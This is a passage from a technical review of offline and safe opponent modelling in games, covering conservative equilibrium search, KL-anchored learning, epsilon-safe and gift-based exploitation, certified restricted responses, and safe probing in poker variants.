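However, the method with the milder penalty never specifically trains the values of combinations of actions in which several players depart from the records at once. Shao and colleagues warn that relying on those values can produce a bad strategy, so in games with continuous actions they improve each player's strategy while keeping the other players to their recorded actions.

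Support constraints can still fail when they are applied to each player separately. Suppose a team of two earns 1 when both wait, earns 2 when only one advances, and loses 10 when both advance, which never happens in the records. If each player usually waits in the records, the other's best response is to advance, so both advance and the team loses 10.

All these players belong to one team, so a designer can at least coordinate them, but an agent with several opponents cannot control which combination of replies it will face.

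### A cautious search for an equilibrium

Nguyen and Wellman's *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* also uses an ensemble penalty, but its agent searches for an equilibrium rather than a way to exploit a particular opponent. The agent must learn the game's rules from records.

They adapted the procedure that Bighashdel and colleagues also used, which keeps adding best responses to a growing set of strategies. Four networks learned the rules and payoffs from the records and replaced the real game during the search. Nguyen and Wellman made three changes:

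- The best response pays a penalty for the largest disagreement between any two networks about the rewards. Penalising disagreement about rewards worked better than penalising disagreement about what happens next.
- In some early training games, the agent faces random play and tries only to minimise disagreement. This favours strategies for which the records also show what happens when the other player deviates.
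- When choosing among the strategies found so far, the procedure uses the networks' highest and lowest payoff estimates to limit the worst plausible *regret*, or gain from deviating.

The test was the bargaining game mentioned earlier. The players divide five to seven items, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. To measure regret, Nguyen and Wellman trained best responses in the real game after the search was over. The table gives the two players' total regret, averaged over ten runs, so lower is better:

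| Records | Cautious search | No penalty | No penalty, mixed with a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 games of random play | 4.23 | 5.09 | 3.85 |
| 1,000 games of random play | 2.40 | 3.74 | 2.96 |
| 2,000 games of random play | 1.66 | 3.28 | 2.83 |
| 500 games of equilibrium play | 2.02 | 2.38 | 2.82 |
| 1,000 games of equilibrium play | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.92 |
| 2,000 games of equilibrium play | 0.88 | 1.40 | 1.92 |

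The cautious search had lower regret than the unpenalised one in all six rows. The difference was significant in four, but the other two, with 500 and 1,000 games of equilibrium play, could be chance. With only 500 random games, simply mixing in a clone did slightly better than the cautious search, perhaps because the networks had too little data even to estimate where they were unreliable.

Disagreement between the networks was a good guide to how badly they predicted a strategy's payoff. But the strongest penalties, which led to the most accurate payoff predictions, also raised regret. They kept the search among strategies whose payoffs the networks predicted well and away from some good ones.

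Nguyen and Wellman found the best settings by measuring regret in the real game, using one kind of dataset, and then used the same settings for the other kinds. Someone who has only recorded data could not measure regret this way, and settings that suit bargaining may not suit another game. Because the networks modelled the game rather than a player, the results also don't show whether disagreement among networks would reveal wrong guesses about a particular opponent's replies.

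### Learning without pessimism

Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to challenge the case for conservative estimates. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang study two-player zero-sum games in which each player makes one decision and incurs a KL penalty for departing from a reference strategy. Their learner fits the payoffs to the records by ordinary least squares, without lowering any estimate to account for scarce data, and then computes the equilibrium of the penalised game.

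They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. Halving the error bound therefore takes twice as much data, rather than the four times as much required by earlier guarantees that relied on pessimism, such as Cui and Du's. Chen and Zhang prove a similar result for games with any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed.

The penalty limits how strongly the learner can react to a mistake, so small errors in the payoffs cause only small changes in strategy. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty has weight w, no action's probability can be more than e^(2/w) times its reference probability. With w = 1, that factor is about 7.4, so an action with a reference probability of 0.1% stays below 1%.

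In the game of Stop, Left and Right, the protection depends entirely on the reference policy. The table uses the randomised version of piKL, with the reference as its anchor policy. The model still predicts that the opponent folds 90% of the time after Right.

| Reference (Stop, Left, Right) | w | Chance of going Right | Average actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.1 | 0% | +0.18 |
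| 49%, 50%, 1% | 1 | 2% | +0.08 |
| 49%, 50%, 1% | 0.1 | 49% | −0.79 |
| One third each | 1 | 45% | −0.75 |

The agent does well if the reference excludes Right, or if the reference makes Right rare and the penalty is heavy. In the other two rows, the agent loses heavily even though its estimates of Left and Stop are exact.

The theorems guarantee nothing in those rows because they assume that the data cover the relevant deviations. *Beyond Pessimism* requires unilateral coverage, and Chen and Zhang require coverage of deviations from the reference. The records must contain Right unless the reference gives it zero probability. In that case the learner can't choose Right, so the reference acts as a support constraint.

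The strength of the guarantee also depends on the anchor. The error bound in *Beyond Pessimism* is proportional to 1/w + 1/w³, so the same guarantee needs about 500 times as many records when w is 0.1 as when w is 1. The bound for many players includes the factor e^(m/w), where m is the number of players. When w is 1, this factor is about 150 for five players and 22,000 for ten.

These results are therefore consistent with the case for conservatism. They show that a learner with adequate coverage and a strong penalty for departing from a reference strategy gains nothing from also lowering its estimates, and may learn more slowly if its guarantee depends on lowering them. Its caution comes instead from the choice of reference and the assumption that the data provide that coverage. Opponents may still be able to exploit the learner's strategy in the original game, which has no such penalty.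 Both papers cover only games with a single decision, where one player can't lead another into an unseen state several turns later.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) follows the same pattern in a single-agent setting. It calls its method pessimism-free because the method draws on many possible models of the environment without penalising disagreement between them. But the method keeps a KL penalty towards a reference strategy, to stop the agent from choosing unfamiliar actions too often.

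### What caution costs

As shown earlier, the agent loses 0.6 per game by avoiding Right if the real opponent folds to it 95% of the time. If the opponent folds 30% of the time, the same caution saves the agent 2.0 per game. A modeller who thinks the opponent is one of these two types should go Right only if the 95% type has a probability above 77%. Caution is the better choice over a wide range of beliefs, but the modeller can't work out from the records how likely each type is.

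Staying within the data gives up the most when an opponent's mistakes lie outside ordinary play. An agent restricted to actions from the self-play records of the poker program PsOpti4, for example, would never make the fourth bet that PsOpti4 mishandles, so it could never profit from the error. Lin and colleagues similarly criticize pessimism in general because it gives up the correct predictions a model could make about unfamiliar situations in order to avoid the wrong ones.

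A stronger penalty can't separate real opportunities from false ones, because neither support constraints nor conservative estimates add information about the opponent. They only determine how the agent acts without that information. An agent limited to fixed records therefore has to give up some real opportunities to protect itself from false ones. It can give up fewer if it knows the payoffs, as in a risk-free deviation, or has sound reasons to think that an unseen state resembles a recorded one.

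## Can an agent limit its losses while it learns how the opponent plays in unseen states?

An agent that can play the real opponent many times can try actions missing from its records and see how the opponent replies. It can also limit its losses from wrong guesses by playing only strategies with low exploitability. If it knows the most it can lose, it also knows how much it can experiment while keeping its losses acceptable.

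### A cap on exploitability

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, define a strategy as *ε-safe* if no opponent can push its expected return more than ε below the value of the game. The agent plays the ε-safe strategy with the highest expected return against its opponent model. When ε is zero, it can only choose among equilibrium strategies, and raising ε allows more strategies until the agent plays a best response to the model.

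In the game of Stop, Left and Right, the value is 0, because the agent can always stop. An opponent who always calls takes 1 from Left and 3 from Right, so a strategy is ε-safe if

(chance of Left) + 3 × (chance of Right) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.3, the agent can go Left in 30% of games or Right in 10%, and stop in the rest. The model estimates that the opponent folds 90% of the time after Right, which gives both plans a modelled return of 0.06 per game. If the estimate were 95%, the agent would go Right in 10% of games, for a modelled return of 0.08. The real opponent folds only 30% of the time, so the agent would lose 0.18 per game. The cap keeps the loss below 0.3, but it doesn't correct the model, and the agent still favours the branch it has no data on.

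A fixed ε also ignores results. McCracken and Bowling's algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, therefore updates the allowance after each game:

new ε = old ε + f + (expected return against the opponent's actual action) − (value of the game).

The term f is a bonus that shrinks over time. It is set to β/t in game t, where β is the largest possible shortfall from the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors β is 1, so the allowance starts at 1 and the agent can throw whatever its model recommends. If it throws paper and the opponent throws rock, the allowance rises to 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5. If the opponent throws scissors instead, the allowance falls to 0.5, and in the next game the agent can follow its model only half the time and must otherwise mix the three throws evenly.

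Over any number of games, the expected total loss can't exceed the sum of the bonuses. For 1,000 games of rock-paper-scissors that sum is about 7.5 points, and the average loss per game shrinks towards zero as play continues.

McCracken and Bowling tested the algorithm with 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which tried to predict its opponents. Each program in turn supplied the model for a safe player, and they ran 50 tournaments per program, with 1,000 games against every rival. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher with the cap than without it. Four scored lower, but none significantly. All 24 safe versions finished above zero, although five of the original programs had finished below it. The weakest programs gained most, as one would expect if the cap mainly prevents losses. A player that chose rock, paper or scissors with equal probability was perfectly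 safe but ranked only 20th of 25.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Safe Policy Selection allows a small loss, but Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) aimed to allow none in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. They had conjectured that an agent could never exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, but then disproved this. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) summarises their rule as tracking the agent's profit from the opponent's mistakes and risking at most that amount.

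It is difficult to measure the agent's profit without including luck. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) gives a method for games in which both players show their cards after each hand. The agent's allowance, k, starts at zero. After each hand, the agent works out the most damaging strategy the opponent could have, given the action the opponent was just seen to take. It then adds to k its own expected return against that strategy, minus the value of the game. As a result, k rises if the observed action was a mistake, but not if the opponent might have been playing perfectly.

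One version of the rule plays an equilibrium strategy until the allowance k is at least as large as the exploitability of a full best response to the model, then switches to that response. Other versions use the allowance as it accumulates.

Ganzfried and Sandholm call an opponent's strategy a *gift* if it does worse than it could against some equilibrium strategy of the agent's, so not every mistake is a gift. In Kuhn poker, a player who folds every queen to a bet gives no gift by doing so. When player 1 follows an equilibrium strategy, a bet comes from the king three times as often as from the jack. Calling with the queen therefore loses 2 chips three times for every time it wins 2, an average loss of 1 chip, the same as folding. In rock-paper-scissors no strategy is a gift, because the equilibrium strategy of playing each move equally often earns zero on average against every opponent,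 including one who always throws rock.

So the agent has to build up the allowance for its bluffs from the opponent's other mistakes. Suppose player 2 is timid enough to pass with a king after player 1 has passed, and player 1 uses the equilibrium strategy with γ = 1. Passing the king costs player 2 an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand. The agent sees this in 5 hands out of 18 and adds 1/9 to its allowance each time. After about 11 hands, it has seen three such passes and its allowance is 1/3, which is the exploitability of the strategy that bluffs with every jack.

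Then the agent can bluff for about one hand. It holds the jack against a queen in only one hand in six. In the other hands, if player 2 makes no visible mistake, the rule deducts the full 1/3, as if a queen would have called. The guarantee requires this deduction because it has to hold over any number of hands against any opponent.

In the game of Stop, Left and Right, the rule never lets the agent do anything but stop, because stopping is the only equilibrium strategy. The opponent then never gets a turn and can't make a mistake, so the allowance stays at zero. An agent that refuses all risk can therefore be unable to learn how its opponent plays. McCracken and Bowling's agent starts with an allowance of 3, so it can try Right in the first game.

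Jeary and Turrini adapt the rule to agents that have only an approximate equilibrium strategy, which is the case in most large games. Their agent protects the worst-case result of its starting strategy rather than the value of the game. This guarantees less, but it also creates more gifts, because the allowance now grows whenever an opponent fails to exploit the flaws in the starting strategy.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

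Li and Huang, whose July 2026 method computes a strategy's worst case before playing it, set the limit in advance instead of waiting for gifts. The agent starts with equilibrium play and reviews its strategy at a few points during the match:

1. **Count.** It groups similar decisions by the opponent into pools, such as "holds a pair and faces a raise", and counts the actions in each pool. Where the cards stay hidden, it divides the count among the hands the opponent could hold.
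2. **Confirm.** It puts a confidence interval around each frequency. The intervals allow for the fact that the agent looks at the data repeatedly and tests many frequencies at once, so that the chance of a single false alarm in the whole match is at most 5%. The agent accepts a deviation only if the entire interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
3. **Model cautiously.** It assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. If the opponent should fold 20% of the time and the interval runs from 35% to 45%, the model adds 15 points to the equilibrium chance of a fold in every information set of that pool. Everywhere else it assumes equilibrium play.
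4. **Solve.** It computes a restricted response, the kind of strategy the Alberta group used to hedge between a model and a free opponent. It begins with little weight on the model and raises the weight by at most two steps per review.
5. **Check.** It computes how much the worst possible opponent could win from the complete strategy, searching the entire game. If the answer is within the budget, the agent plays exactly that strategy. Otherwise it discards it and keeps or returns to one that passes.

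The last step doesn't use the opponent model, so no error in the model can push the exploitability above the budget. The pools do introduce guesses, because a deviation seen in one information set changes the prediction for others that may never have come up. A wrong guess can still reduce the gain.

The main tests used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, two rounds of betting and 288 information sets. Li and Huang built 24 flawed opponents. Half played perfectly except for one or two blunders, and half deviated slightly everywhere. The table gives the gain over equilibrium play near the end of 800 hands and the highest exploitability of any strategy played, both in chips per hand:

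| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no gate: equilibrium play until trial hands prove profitable, then a full best response | 0.034 | not checked |
| Mixture: full best response to the model in half the hands, equilibrium play in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with a fixed weight of 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Certified restricted response, budget 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |
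| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The certified method gained 6.2 times as much as the gate, largely because the gate rarely acted. The certified method gained slightly less than the mixture but was less than a tenth as exploitable. Another method, which immediately played an uncapped best response to a model built from confidence bounds, fell to −0.66 chips per hand against one of the mildly flawed opponents.

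The mixture used the same cautious model, which assumes equilibrium play wherever it has no evidence. A best response to this model is dangerous because many actions earn exactly the same against equilibrium play, and the best response picks among them arbitrarily. It often takes one action every time where a safe strategy would mix, and a real opponent can punish this. In a separate test with perfectly accurate models, the best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable.

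The fixed restricted response did almost as well as the certified one and also kept its exploitability under 0.15, but only by luck. With a weight of 0.7, its exploitability reached 0.248 on a smaller set of opponents, and without the check nobody would have known in advance which weight was safe. The certified method gained only about 18% of what a best response to the true strategies would have earned.

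The budget also applies to each hand separately, so an exploitability of 0.15 chips per hand permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule permits none. An agent could combine the two by letting the budget depend on the gifts it has received so far.

### Why the exact check needs a small game

The worst-case calculation took 3 milliseconds in Leduc, but it visits every position in the game, so it is infeasible for full-size poker. An approximate search for the worst opponent would not be a substitute, because it could miss the most damaging strategy and underestimate exploitability. A cap on losses requires an estimate that is guaranteed not to be too low. Li and Huang leave finding a sound approximation to future work.

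Programs for larger games plan a limited distance ahead during play and offer different guarantees. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, balance safety and exploitation within this kind of search. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) considers traditional safety too strict for this setting and requires only that exploiting an opponent not make the agent more exploitable than it would otherwise be.

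Most of these searches assume that the opponent plays rationally beyond the point where planning stops, so they can't exploit later mistakes. Milec and colleagues also use the opponent model beyond that point, which more than doubled the return against opponents who made mistakes there. But they take the model as given, and using a learned model further ahead means relying on more of its guesses. Their agent hedges with a restricted Nash response.

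### What a trial is worth

A cap on losses limits how much the agent can lose by not knowing how the opponent plays, but it gives the agent no new information about the opponent. The agent has to play Right to find out how the opponent replies to it.

As before, Right yields 2.0 less per game than Left if the opponent folds 30% of the time, and 0.6 more if the opponent folds 95% of the time.

Suppose these are the only two possibilities. The agent tries Right ten times and keeps going Right if the opponent folds at least eight times. Otherwise it goes Left for good. This test recognises the timid opponent 98.8% of the time and mistakes the stubborn one for the timid one 0.16% of the time. The agent can also save money by giving up at the third call, since eight folds are then impossible. That reduces the average cost of testing a stubborn opponent from 20 to about 8.6. The table shows how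 many games the match must last before testing beats going Left throughout:

| Chance that the opponent is timid | Always ten trials | Stop at the third call |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 15 |
| 10% | about 320 | about 140 |
| 1% | about 7,100 | about 3,000 |

With only one game, the agent needed a chance above 77% to justify going Right, but over 1,000 games, a 10% chance is more than enough reason to try Right and see how the opponent plays.

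Running fewer trials does not always reduce the agent's losses. With five trials and a threshold of four folds, the agent mistakes a stubborn opponent for a timid one 3% of the time. If it never reconsiders, it loses so much from that mistake that the break-even length at a 10% chance rises to roughly 2,700 games. An agent that kept counting folds after making its choice would avoid most of this loss.

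The agent loses more when it has many branches to test. If there were a hundred branches like Right, with a stubborn opponent in each, the agent would lose about 860 ruling them all out. In a longer game the agent may also have to play badly for several turns to reach the state it wants to observe, and may often fail to reach it.

Some trials, however, add no risk. In Kuhn poker, player 1 can switch from γ = 0, which never shows how player 2 answers a bet, to γ = 1, which is just as safe. Player 2 then faces a bet while holding the queen in 2 hands out of 9. Hoehn and colleagues chose among equally good strategies in this way to learn faster.

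### Hidden cards

Visiting a state often is not enough if the agent can't see what happened there. Folds hide the opponent's cards, which is why a model based only on revealed hands would predict no folds at all. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, works out how far this bias extends in general. If the agent counts only hands that reach a showdown, where the players reveal their cards, the recorded frequency of an action approaches

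(real frequency) × (chance of a showdown after that action) / (overall chance of a showdown).

Suppose that with a certain card the opponent calls 40% of the time, raises 20% and folds 40%, and that 80% of the calls and half of the raises lead to a showdown. The showdown records will contain 76% calls, 24% raises and no folds. Even the ratio of calls to raises is wrong, at 3.2 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. With more hands, the confidence intervals narrow around these frequencies and exclude the true ones.

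An agent could avoid this bias by using only public information, such as how often the opponent folds overall, but two opponents can fold equally often with different hands. One might fold its weak hands, while the other folds some strong hands and calls with weak ones. The agent should respond to them differently, but it can't tell them apart from public information, however long it passively watches.

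The agent can estimate how often the opponent folded a hidden card by subtracting the calls it saw from the number of times the opponent should have faced a bet with that card. In Kuhn poker with γ = 1, player 2's queen should face a bet in about 200 hands out of 900. If player 1 sees the queen call 50 times, player 2 must have folded it about 150 times. This works because a call in Kuhn poker always leads to a showdown. In longer games, a player can call now and fold later, and the card stays hidden. The agent therefore has to check and call until the hand reaches a showdown, which Guo calls a *reveal probe*.

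Probing this way can lead to large losses, so Guo asks how often an agent can do it while keeping its losses within a set limit. The *safe observation capacity* of a situation is the highest rate at which the agent can bring it about with a strategy whose worst case is at most ρ below the agent's guaranteed result. This rate counts only the agent's own choices and the deal. For Right in the constructed game, the capacity is ρ/3, so an agent with ρ = 0.3 can go Right in one game out of ten and needs about 100 games for ten trials. Halving ρ doubles the number of games needed. For the queen facing a bet in Kuhn poker, the capacity is 2/9 even when ρ is zero.

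Guo proves that capacity increases with ρ but with diminishing returns. When a probe can reveal every reply except a fold, the number of hands needed to estimate a frequency to within a given error is inversely proportional to the capacity, to how often the opponent's own choices allow the observation, and to the square of the error. Under certain conditions, no other safe method can do substantially better. The agent can therefore use capacity to determine in advance which gaps in its model it has time to fill.

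### Probing in practice

Guo tested this on a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of hold'em, with a ρ of half a chip. One agent played a million hands with its safe starting strategy and used only public information. The other spent 200,000 hands looking for public frequencies that seemed unusual, and then 800,000 probing the situations behind them, about 356 of a possible 2,160. A third agent probed at random. The opponent folded too often in the last round:

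| Method | Certified gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 0.485 | 0.688 |
| Random probes | 0.588 | 0.765 |
| Targeted probes | 0.692 | 0.810 |

The *certified gain* is how much more than its original guarantee the agent's final strategy would earn against the least favourable opponent that still fits the data. Targeted probing raised it from 0.485 to 0.692. The actual gain rose by less, from 0.688 to 0.810, close to the 0.828 that an agent that fully knew the opponent could have earned under the same cap. Much of the benefit of probing was therefore greater certainty about a gain the agent was already making. Against two other flawed opponents, the agent earned slightly more in practice with random probes than with targeted ones, although its certified gain was at least as high with targeted probes.

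A harder test used an opponent whose public behaviour was exactly normal but who folded and called with the wrong cards. With public information alone, the agent could not certify any gain, however many hands it played. An agent that reserved 40% of a million hands for probing a fixed set of situations, whether or not they looked suspicious, detected this opponent in all 30 runs and raised no false alarms in 30 runs against a normal one. Its final strategy had a certified return of 0.655, up from −0.065. An agent that probes only where play already looks odd can therefore miss this kind of mistake.

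These figures measure how well the final strategy does and exclude what the agent won or lost while probing. A million hands is also far more than anyone plays against one person.

An agent can lose less by experimenting before the match. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a network on 50 artificial Leduc players, so the agent's losses were only simulated. While the network was learning to predict the players' actions, the agent played an equilibrium strategy but took a random legal action 15% of the time, so that the network would also see replies to moves that equilibrium play avoids. In the constructed game, the same rate of random actions would make an agent go Right in 5% of games and cut its average from 0.20 to 0.09.

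Against 12 new opponents, the trained agent won an average of 0.106 big blinds (the unit for bets) per hand more than equilibrium play. It gained 0.821 against the wildest opponent, but lost 0.171 against one that called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. They did not train a version without the random actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much those actions helped. The test opponents were also generated the same way as the training ones, so the training data wouldn't cover a real player whose replies follow some other pattern.

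### When there is too little evidence

Li and Huang's agent acts only on deviations it has confirmed, which takes a long time. It needs on the order of 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, and an 800-hand match supplied between 40 and 155 per pool. In a version of the test with intervals better suited to long matches, the agent acted against only 1 of the 12 mildly flawed opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. With a larger deck, the numbers were 0, 1 and 4.

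The agent can also miss big mistakes if they occur in rare situations. Three opponents in the game with the larger deck made blunders worth 1.30 to 1.39 chips per hand to a best response, but the agent gained nothing from any of them in 800 hands. The blunders occurred when the opponent held a pair and faced a bet, which happened too rarely under equilibrium play for the agent to confirm them. A best response would have created this situation much more often. The agent's loss limit left room for some exploitation, but the agent lacked the evidence to attempt it and made no special effort to collect any.

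The yes/no gate played trial hands against suspected weaknesses 10% of the time, but it often neither confirmed a weakness nor ruled it out. It kept taking losses on these trials and ended with a net loss against 3 of the 24 opponents. An agent that probes this way needs a rule for when to stop testing a suspected weakness, as well as a cap on probing.

An agent with little data can wait for strong evidence of a weakness before exploiting it. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (2011) describes an agent that keeps a set of strategies the opponent might be using, large enough to include the true one with high probability, and exploits only the weaknesses that the set supports. An agent can shorten the wait by pooling similar situations or by starting from knowledge of similar players, but both methods reintroduce guesses. A human opponent may leave after 50 hands, which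 is so few that the agent's play would depend almost entirely on its prior beliefs.

### When the opponent notices

Every estimate so far has assumed that the opponent's strategy stays fixed during the trials, but an opponent could easily notice a run of odd moves and might adapt to it. McCracken and Bowling point out that an opponent who knows how a modeller works can predict its next move and prepare a reply. In the constructed game, such an opponent could fold to all ten trials of Right and call from then on. It would lose 10 points on the ten folds and win 12 on the next four calls.

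A cap protects against this kind of trap because it makes no assumption about how the opponent behaves. Li and Huang tested this with an opponent that showed an obvious weakness until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the most damaging reply. The capped agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same agent without a cap. Against an opponent that computed the perfect counter-strategy every time the agent changed its own, average losses were at most a few hundredths of a chip per hand with the cap and 1.79 chips without it.

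Guo's worst-case guarantee also holds against an opponent who adapts, but the frequencies estimated from the probes are meaningful only if the opponent plays the same way throughout. If the opponent notices the probing and replies differently, the agent learns how it responds to being probed, and may then optimise against behaviour that ends when the probing does. Spacing the probes further apart makes them harder to notice, but gives the opponent more time to change for other reasons.

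In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) instead aim to remove the opponent's incentive to exploit the agent. Their agent tries out several strategies, each suited to a different class of opponent, and watches for signs that the other player is taking advantage of its willingness to adapt. If it finds them, it switches to a strategy that enforces a fair division of the rewards.
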